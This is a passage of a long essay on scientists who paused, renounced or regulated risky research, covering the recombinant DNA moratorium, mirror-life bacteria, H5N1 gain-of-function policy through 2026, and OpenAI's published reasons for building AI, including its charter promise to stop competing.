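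For most signers, the pledge probably meant not starting SDI work, which demanded less of them than leaving a project would have. Giving up money they might have received could still be a real sacrifice, as a physicist writing in The Texas Observer (1986) suggested by joking that SDI had ended all worries about a future as a poor academic. Physicists were not unanimous. In January 1986, Physics Today ran a news article titled *Some Physicists Speak Out in Favor of Star Wars Research*.

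The signers hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting SDI, but there is little sign that they changed the budget. Congress had cut $400 million from the administration's request in 1984, before the pledge existed. In July 1985, when the pledge had barely begun to spread, Mohr already expected a cut of at least $700 million that year. That December, Parnas testified before a congressional committee that the software would be open to catastrophic failure (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). Congress increased the programme's funding over the next few years.

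## Biologists who halted their own experiments: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Parnas and the physicists who boycotted SDI opposed a Pentagon programme, but biologists have twice called for a halt to their own research before it had harmed anyone. In 1974 molecular biologists stopped some of their experiments with recombinant DNA, and resumed most of them after agreeing on precautions. Fifty years later, a group that included scientists who had hoped to build bacteria from mirror-image molecules concluded that nobody should build them.

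### Berg's postponed experiment and the moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms with enzymes and joining them together. They put it into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes each time it divides and may also make the proteins those genes encode.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Laboratories used *E. coli* because it was easy to grow and, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, arguably the best-understood species in the world. But it also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who studied tumour viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and called Berg to object that an escaped bacterium might carry the virus's genes into people.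 Berg consulted colleagues, found that nobody could rule this out, and postponed the experiment. His laboratory still joined SV40 DNA to other DNA in test tubes, where it could not multiply.

Two years later the technique had become much easier. At the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had gotten spliced DNA to copy itself inside *E. coli*. At the attendees' request, the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences and asked it to consider the hazards. The academy asked Berg to lead a study group.

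In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The second kind included the experiment Berg had already postponed.

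The eleven signers, who included Boyer and Cohen, admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might prevent worthwhile experiments. They wanted it to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

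Many scientists protested the biologists' moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* found a precedent in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany could use. Unlike the biologists, who stopped their experiments and published freely, those physicists continued their experiments and kept the results secret.

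### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and journalists. The scientists knew of no practical application for recombinant DNA yet, but the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* predicted "significant practical utility in the future".

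The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. They wanted to postpone a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

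In June 1976 the NIH turned these principles into guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and prohibited some experiments. The guidelines applied only to scientists with federal funding, so companies could ignore them.

### The evidence for relaxing the rules

Most of the reassuring evidence concerned K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that nearly all the laboratories used. Decades of growth in laboratories had left K-12 poorly suited to the human gut, and when volunteers swallowed large numbers of the bacteria, the strain soon disappeared from their bodies. Specialists in infectious disease reviewed the evidence at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and agreed that adding foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic.

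Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested a risk very close to the one that had first worried Pollack. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. This was the second kind of experiment that Berg's group had asked people to defer, so they did it in a maximum-containment laboratory.

The NIH began loosening its guidelines on recombinant DNA at the end of 1978 and continued over the next few years, until most routine experiments needed little more than ordinary good laboratory practice. By then many laboratories had used the technique for years without any known case of illness from it.

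This evidence justified relaxing the rules for K-12. It was weaker for other organisms, and the Falmouth finding about epidemics did not rule out harm to a single laboratory worker. The people weighing the evidence also had more reason to want the rules gone than in 1974, since bacteria had begun making human insulin in 1978. But the biologists had identified the missing facts in advance and then gathered them. Nobody at Los Alamos had done this for the argument accepted at Wilson's meeting.

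### What the organisers left out

The Asilomar organisers limited the agenda to accidental biohazards, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Leaving out weapons was partly excusable, because a treaty banning them was about to enter into force. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was then setting up a secret programme to make pathogens more dangerous through genetic engineering, and containment rules for honest laboratories could not have stopped it.

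Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, objects to the nostalgia about Asilomar. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), he calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Technical matters dominated, nobody discussed whom the technology would affect, and the participants began drawing up guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability.

Scientists also kept control of the decision. The researchers who wanted to use the technique judged its hazards, and the agency that paid for their work wrote the rules. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say only because their city council intervened in 1976, when Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The council halted those experiments for several months and appointed a board of citizens without expertise in the field. The board heard both sides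 and let the research proceed with a few extra safeguards. Its members understood the question, which weakens the case for leaving it to specialists, though they reached much the same answer as the specialists.

Campos helped organise a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. This time the programme included biological weapons, artificial intelligence and organisms meant for release outside the laboratory, and the organisers invited many people who were not biologists. The meeting produced appeals and recommendations but no rules comparable to those of 1976. Participants also discussed synthetic cells, including mirror cells, which some of the researchers working to create them had just renounced.

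### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which have medical uses. The body's enzymes fit molecules by shape and have trouble breaking down the mirror versions, so a mirror drug can last longer in the body.

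A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such reversed molecules. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once. Scientists would have to build it in a laboratory. They would first need a way to assemble an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts, which nobody has yet done, and could then repeat the process with mirror parts.

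In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in Science, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explained why a mirror bacterium might be deadly. Bacteria constantly enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. To do so, immune cells must recognise their molecules, cut up their proteins and display the pieces, which helps start the production of antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. If the same were true of a whole mirror bacterium, it could multiply unchecked inside people, animals and probably plants.

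Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium. Many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it, and most natural antibiotics might not affect it. It would have trouble finding food because it could not use many ordinary nutrients, but some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli* can grow well on those alone. Engineers could also give a mirror bacterium the genes to digest ordinary glucose.

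In "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024), 38 scientists wrote that they could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not think safeguards would be enough. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but it might evolve out of that dependence, or someone could deliberately remove it. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but they could not protect ecosystems such as forests.

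The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Resistance to viruses follows almost directly from chemistry, since a virus has to use its host's machinery to copy itself. The claim about immunity is extrapolated from experiments on single molecules to a whole organism. The claim about ecosystems is the least certain, because it depends on how a bacterium that does not exist would compete with natural bacteria.

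### How its would-be builders changed their minds

The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* recalls that a letter in Science had already warned of the danger in 1992, after chemists had made the first mirror-image protein. The letter said that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life" and that anyone who wanted to make them should consider this first. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told Ornes that biologists had not taken the threat seriously because mirror life seemed so far away.

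In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation. They chose mirror bacteria, hoping to learn how cells work and to use the bacteria to make mirror drugs. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended, remembers that everybody thought the idea was cool and that "There was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room". The foundation awarded two grants that year worth nearly $4 million together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Ornes reports that Chinese and German funders also backed mirror biology.

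The doubts came from outside this group. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was studying biosecurity with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. He became worried about mirror life, and in February 2022 he explained his reasoning to Relman over dinner, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman found no flaw in the argument, and neither did the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he took it to.

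Relman, the chemist and Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, and others then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten all life. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had shared one of the 2019 grants, joined them. She told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks herself. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps of the immune response, since the cells that first detect an invader use chiral receptors and might never trigger the later steps. Glass said he began to feel ill as he realised that his work of the past 20 years might help make a catastrophe possible.

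In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass wrote that they had looked forward to the field's success but "changed [their] minds" when they learned how deadly mirror bacteria might be. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the biochemist Michael Kay also gave up the field's goal. Adamala and colleagues reported that most of them had been sceptical of the danger at first.

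The expected benefit had also shrunk. Szostak explained in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that advances in chemistry had made mirror cells unnecessary for producing drugs. The other motive, he said, was "just that it's a challenge". Oppenheimer had called the hydrogen bomb technically sweet for much the same reason. The original justification for mirror bacteria had therefore weakened, but nobody had compared the larger risk with the smaller benefit until Esvelt started asking.

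The group published its article in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that such organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders not to support such work and wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new limits on making mirror molecules for medicine and wanted most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

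Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the early inquiry and helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that now leads work on the issue. This funding is a reasonable ground for suspecting bias, since a foundation looking for catastrophes is likely to find them. But the authors who had worked on synthetic or mirror cells had more to lose than to gain by agreeing that mirror life was dangerous, and according to the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, the institute's staff received no funding for the research.

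### The objections

Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, says mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium that could hold back useful medicine. Few people dispute the long timescale. In a later Think Global Health article, two of the Science authors put mirror bacteria 10 to 30 years away. The Congressional Research Service cites the technical report's estimate that building them within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion.

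A long delay weakens the case for urgent restrictions, but it also means banning construction of the organism now would sacrifice little. The dispute with Zhu is about earlier stages. Adamala would stop at the mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly easy. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might make drugs more efficiently than chemistry can, and he thinks a ribosome is still far from an organism. If he is right about the drugs, patients would lose some benefit under a ban that began where Adamala would stop, but not under a ban on mirror bacteria alone.

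Other critics doubt the danger itself. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that he does not expect mirror organisms any time soon and is not sure they would be a threat if someone made them. He ranks them about number 382 among threats to humanity, though he wants more study. Some scientists point out that certain sugars occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even on pathogens, and that the immune system recognises both. This is good evidence against total immune blindness, but it does not show that the body could clear a whole mirror infection, which requires more than recognising sugars.

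Experiments with mirror molecules could reduce this uncertainty without anyone building a mirror bacterium, and both sides favour them. Esvelt would go further than most of his colleagues and pause the work, perhaps indefinitely. He says nobody has seriously challenged the central hypothesis and the open questions are mostly about which mirror bacterium would be worst. Ellington's doubts about the threat suggest Esvelt overstates the agreement.

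### Meetings and rules, 2025–26

The authors had promised public discussion, and conferences followed in Paris and Manchester in 2025. That autumn, at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the US National Academies held a workshop on the science, risks and benefits of mirror biology and on how to govern the steps towards a mirror bacterium. By then, much of the argument had moved from whether to build mirror life to which earlier steps to allow.

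The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has since announced that it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board described the risks of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high and proposed a global forum to work out how to govern it.

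The United States went furthest. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. A one-line footnote extends the funding ban to the creation of mirror organisms. Eleven days later, in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still wrote that governments had not set out policy responses, perhaps because the footnote was easy to miss.

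The policy has the same main weakness as the 1976 guidelines, because its ban applies only to federal funding. According to another footnote, stopping all such research would take further legislation. In most cases, researchers may also still design an organism purely on a computer. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by scientists who helped host a meeting in Singapore in September 2026, notes that no binding global ban exists.

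Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported a synthetic cell made from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, though it was not alive in the usual sense. It was not a mirror cell, but learning to build ordinary cells is also the first step towards building mirror ones. The scientists who renounced mirror bacteria have not renounced this research, which they had openly argued was valuable enough to continue.

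### Why the biologists resumed one line of work and not the other

The biologists who raised concerns about recombinant DNA in 1974 could test them safely. Rowe and Martin used a weakened bacterium and a mouse virus in a sealed laboratory, so a bad result would have harmed only mice. Nobody can test a mirror bacterium this way, because researchers would first have to create it, and if they succeeded, others could follow their method. Experiments on mirror molecules can answer part of the question, but they cannot show how a living mirror bacterium would spread.

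Recombinant DNA also let biologists isolate and copy almost any gene, which they could do in no other way. But chemists can already make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Even if the two risks had looked equally large, biologists would have had a much better reason to resume recombinant DNA research than to pursue mirror bacteria.

Both groups put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, and in both cases someone outside the project was the first to question the work. Pollack, who did not work for Berg, questioned the recombinant DNA research, and Esvelt, who had no mirror-cell grant, questioned the research on mirror life. Berg and Adamala deserve credit for listening to them.

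Berg's colleagues gave up experiments they could have run that summer, whereas Adamala and Glass's goal was at least a decade away. Adamala and Glass will find their decision harder to keep once mirror life becomes feasible. Glass said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a future drug company promising to build mirror life safely and asking the public to trust its containment.

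## Influenza experiments and rules that require repeated review

By 2011, two groups of virologists had altered H5N1, a deadly bird flu, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The NIH helped fund both. The work alarmed critics, but unlike mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, the altered virus already existed.

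Flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments in January 2012 and ended the pause a year later. The US government has since written and replaced several sets of rules for dangerous research. The latest set requires scientists to keep reviewing their work while it is under way, though mainly for its danger rather than its purpose.

### What the ferret experiments were for

By early 2012 H5N1 had killed about 60% of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections. The true death rate was probably lower, because doctors were more likely to test people who were very ill. Most victims had caught the virus from poultry, and it rarely passed from one person to another. Virologists study flu in ferrets because the animals catch and spread it much as people do. Neither group's virus killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, but nobody could be sure how either virus would affect people.

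Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to find out whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic, because some virologists thought it could not adapt to spread between mammals. They also argued that health officials could watch for the same genetic changes in wild viruses, and that the results would help scientists prepare vaccines and drugs.

The first of these reasons no longer applied once both groups had shown that H5N1 could spread between ferrets. That result answered the question as far as ferret experiments could, so further experiments needed a different justification. The arguments that the research would help with surveillance and vaccines had no such endpoint, so somebody had to check whether it was helping.

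Critics such as Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, doubted that the experiments would help countries detect dangerous flu strains. The same genetic change can have different effects in different strains, and most countries sampled too few animals to notice a warning in time. He also thought scientists could learn more from safer methods, such as studying single viral proteins. Defenders replied that only tests of a whole virus in living animals can show whether it spreads.

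An outbreak of H5N1 influenza in American dairy cattle later gave each side some support. Scientists searched the virus's genes for known signs of adaptation to mammals. But the virus had probably entered the herds in late 2023, and officials did not identify it in cows until March 2024. Knowing the warning signs is useful only if someone is collecting samples to check for them.

The two sides disagreed even more about the risk. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, used past infection rates among workers in high-containment laboratories to estimate that each laboratory working on such a virus had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier answered that they had relied on data from laboratories with weaker precautions than his, and he put the risk many times lower. Serious accidents are rare, so both estimates were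 based on little data.

### The researchers' own pause

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the two groups publish their conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals.

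The influenza researchers said they would use the pause to explain the benefits of their research and the precautions they took, and to give governments and other organisations time to discuss what to do. In planning to explain the benefits, they assumed that the benefits existed. They did not name any finding that would persuade them to stop permanently. Berg's group had done better in 1974 by making its moratorium depend on learning more about the hazards.

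The public debate in the following months was largely about publication and safety. Participants at a WHO meeting in February favoured eventually publishing both papers in full and extending the pause. The advisory board reconsidered in March, after the scientists revised their manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, and both appeared by the end of June.

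The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, a year after it began. They wrote that scientists with approval from their governments and institutions had a public-health responsibility to resume. Those who worked in the United States or relied on U.S. funding still had to wait for the U.S. government to set its conditions.

The organisers of the pause therefore re-examined the safeguards and the public explanation of the research, but not its purpose. The funder re-examined the purpose in February 2013, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, set seven conditions for funding these H5N1 experiments. Two of them concerned purpose. The research question had to matter greatly to public health, and there had to be no safer way to answer it.

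### How review became a rule

The 2013 conditions covered only one kind of flu experiment. The broader American rules changed repeatedly, and only some versions required anyone to review the work again after it had begun.

| Rule | Who reviews | At what point | What prompts a new review | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 policy | Funding agencies | Proposals and current projects | Progress reports | The agency, by ending funding |
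| September 2014 policy | The lead scientist, then a committee at the institution | Before and during work with listed agents | The scientist's report of a change; a yearly check of the safety plan | The institution or the agency |
| October 2014 funding pause | NIH, for exceptions | Immediately | No routine trigger | The government, by withholding money |
| 2017 framework | An HHS panel, if the funding agency refers the project | Before funding | Unexpected results that the scientist reports | The agency |
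| May 2024 policy | The scientist, the institution and the agency, plus a federal department for the riskiest work | Before funding and during the work | A finding that the work now falls under the policy | The institution or the agency |
| May 2025 executive order | Grant holders and agencies | Immediately, for current projects | The order itself | The agency, by suspending or ending funding |
| July 2026 policy | The scientist, the institution and a single federal panel | Before funding, continuously and at least yearly | A change that increases the risk | The scientist, who has to halt; the agency, by withdrawing money |

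The policies of 2012 and 2014 applied to seven kinds of experiment with 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Scientists could easily tell whether the agent or toxin they studied was on the list, but if it wasn't, the policies gave them no criteria for assessing their work.

A series of accidents led to the funding pause of October 2014. That summer, workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned that they might have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency discovered that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox also turned up on the NIH campus. The White House then stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, and asked scientists to pause those already running. The scientific case for the experiments had not changed, but officials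 now had less reason to trust laboratory containment.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when HHS adopted a new framework. Its reviewers had to find that no equally effective and less risky method could answer the scientific question. This was a real test of whether the dangerous work was needed, but the panel applied it before funding, not at intervals afterwards. HHS approved new flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier under this framework.

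The May 2024 policy replaced the earlier ones and made continuing assessment more explicit. According to NIH, it extended the dual-use rules to a much wider set of dangerous agents and added a second category for pathogens that scientists might make more likely to cause a pandemic. NIH published its plans for carrying out the policy in January 2025, as West and Bohn (2025) describe in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement policy and a halt to "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

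Two days after the order, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would refuse new applications for such work, and it told all grant holders to search their current projects for it. The University of Maine reported to its researchers that a second notice, in June, ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries with inadequate oversight. NIH would suspend other such research at least until the new policy was ready. Grant holders thus had to re-examine work already under way, but only to decide whether it met a definition, which did not establish whether the work was still useful.

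### What a scientist now has to do

The U.S. government's policy of 20 July 2026 places the first duty on the principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. Under the policy, investigators "will continuously evaluate their federally funded life sciences research" to make sure it is not potentially dangerous gain-of-function research.

The policy lists seven outcomes to look for, such as a germ that spreads more easily, infects new species or resists treatment. Research counts as dangerous if it aims at one of these outcomes, achieves it or carries a substantial risk of it, and could also seriously harm society. Federal agencies may not fund it. The threshold for potentially dangerous research is lower, and work meets it if relevant experts would consider the chance of such an outcome more than trivial. Agencies may fund this work if a single federal panel reviews it and confirms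 that it is not in the forbidden category.

An investigator's duty during the work depends on what has changed:

- If a project that the panel never saw starts to look potentially dangerous, the investigator should halt it, analyse its risks and benefits with a committee at the institution, and inform the funder.
- If a project has passed the panel and "the research or context changes to increase the potential DGOF risk" (DGOF stands for dangerous gain-of-function), "the research should be halted". The investigator then tells the institution and the funder, who determine whether the safety plan needs changing or the project needs another review.
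- If any project may have become the forbidden kind, the investigator "will halt the research immediately" and report it within 24 hours.

The word "context" extends the duty to changes outside the laboratory. For example, if a cheap new machine lets far more people copy an altered virus, the risk grows even though the experiment hasn't changed. The investigator should then stop the work and report the increased risk.

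The policy requires a halt when the risk increases, but not when the expected benefit falls. If another team produces a vaccine that makes the experiment unnecessary, the policy does not require the work to stop. The investigator and the institution's committee compare risks with benefits before funding, and again if an increase in risk interrupts the work. The committee also checks every project that has passed the panel, at least once a year. This check covers whether the team is following its safety plan and whether the precautions are still adequate, so a project that no longer has a purpose can pass it every year.

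An investigator who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous research can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for the advocacy group Biosafety Now, welcomes the decision to put responsibility squarely on investigators. Investigators know their experiments best but also have the most to lose by stopping, so each year the policy lets the federal panel audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work is not dangerous.

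Separate rules cover accidents. NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA, which grew out of Asilomar, require high-containment laboratories to immediately report any spill that may have exposed someone, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing those guidelines with a policy for all biohazards.

### What is in force in late 2026

The July policy replaced the one from 2024, but agencies needed time to set up the new system. One passage gives them 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told institutions to comply with the policy, but said that projects NIH had already flagged would stay paused until the agency's own requirements were ready.

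In late November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described those projects as paused and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The suspension that began in 2025 was therefore still stopping them, and NIH had not yet opened the new route for restarting them.

### Whether the rules have worked

The available figures cover how often officials intervened, but not how many accidents they prevented. The 2014 funding pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later made exceptions for 10 of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Under the 2017 framework, HHS had reviewed only three projects by early 2023. In 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute over the new policy. These figures do not show that dangerous research became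 more common, because each rule defined such research differently.

Three reviews in five years could mean that scientists proposed very few such experiments, or that agencies failed to refer them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave some support to the second explanation in January 2023. The framework required agencies to refer research that they could reasonably anticipate would create a more dangerous pathogen, but the GAO found that it gave no standard for judging what could be reasonably anticipated. Two officials could therefore disagree in good faith about whether to refer the same proposal.

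The best-documented rule for stopping research partway through applied to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on an NIH grant. In 2016, during the funding pause, NIH and EcoHealth agreed that the team would stop and report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The duty to re-examine requires clear conditions like this one, which settle in advance what counts as a reason to stop.

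NIH said in 2021 that an experiment on mice had produced a result EcoHealth should have reported immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had described the result in its 2018 progress report and that nobody at NIH had objected. If EcoHealth was right, NIH received the warning and did not act on it. NIH also said that the viruses in this experiment were too different from the virus that causes covid-19 to have turned into it. In January 2023 the HHS inspector general found that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively. One of EcoHealth's later progress reports had arrived almost two years late.

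Checking is even harder when the laboratory is abroad. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* reports that the Wuhan institute refused to cooperate with its American partner after the pandemic, so investigators could not retrieve records of research that NIH had funded. In 2023, GAO found that NIH had failed to take near-term steps to manage the risks of funding research abroad. NIH then acted on GAO's recommendations.

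The 2026 policy should produce better evidence, because the new federal panel has to publish its recommendations every year. These recommendations will show how many projects the panel approved or turned down, but not how many investigators noticed a danger and kept quiet.

### Complaints that the rules are too weak and too strict

Critics of the earlier policies complained that a list of known germs misses new dangers. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the 2026 policy replaces the list with an assessment of what the research might lead to. Wain-Hobson supports this change because no list can anticipate everything that biologists might try, and he expects the policy to forbid experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Privately funded research remains a gap, but the policy narrows it by requiring institutions that receive federal life-science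 funds to look for such work in their own laboratories and report it annually.

The broader definition is also harder to apply. The law-firm summary *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, on Mondaq, notes that institutions will need a defensible way to distinguish a substantial risk from a possible one. A substantial risk makes an experiment ineligible for funding, while a possible one sends it to the panel. Lipsitch has long wanted stricter oversight, but he said in a report carried by 虎嗅网 that the policy might prove either too lax or too strict in practice.

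Other scientists mainly fear that the policy will block useful research. In the same report, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University accuses the government of trying to frighten people away from all work on infectious disease. Some of the suspended projects study tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some study antibodies with no direct connection to a pathogen. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) as warning that the policy will "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training.

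The government responds that the policy does not prohibit essential medical products or defences against biological weapons. The panel should normally finish a review within 90 days, or within 30 in an expedited case, such as a declared health emergency. These limits are reasonable if the panel keeps to them. By late November 2026, however, they had not helped the tuberculosis projects, which NIH had suspended for longer than the flu researchers paused their own work.

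## The reasons AI companies gave for building, and whether they still hold

American biologists who receive federal funding must now halt an experiment if it becomes more dangerous, while the companies that train the most capable AI systems mostly decide for themselves when to stop. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published their reasons for building the technology, and several of those reasons depend on facts that outsiders can check.

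### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", so it could focus on benefiting humanity. OpenAI assumed that a laboratory could do leading research without investors who expected a profit, but this proved false. It has since restructured into a for-profit business. In November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

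OpenAI's descriptions of its purpose changed too. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the founding announcement, in which the founders wanted AI to spread as broadly "as is possible safely". The version of that sentence on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the same word from its mission statement when it restructured. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 revision cut the statement to one sentence, about artificial general intelligence benefiting all of humanity. A shorter mission statement gives critics less to hold the company to, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI does less safety work.

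In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most paid work better than people can. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for precautions, so it made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

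Few people on dangerous projects have said in advance what would make them stop, and the physicists who feared a German bomb had not agreed on a condition as precise as OpenAI's. But OpenAI was to judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close it was to building AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements, so it could always decide that no rival qualified.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one of the ways the company had tried to give itself good incentives. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles left the promise out, although the Charter on its website still contained it in June. By then, Anthropic was an obvious candidate. Former OpenAI employees had founded it in 2021 with safety as its stated priority, and it was competing with OpenAI for the lead. People can reasonably disagree about whether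 Anthropic has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, but OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

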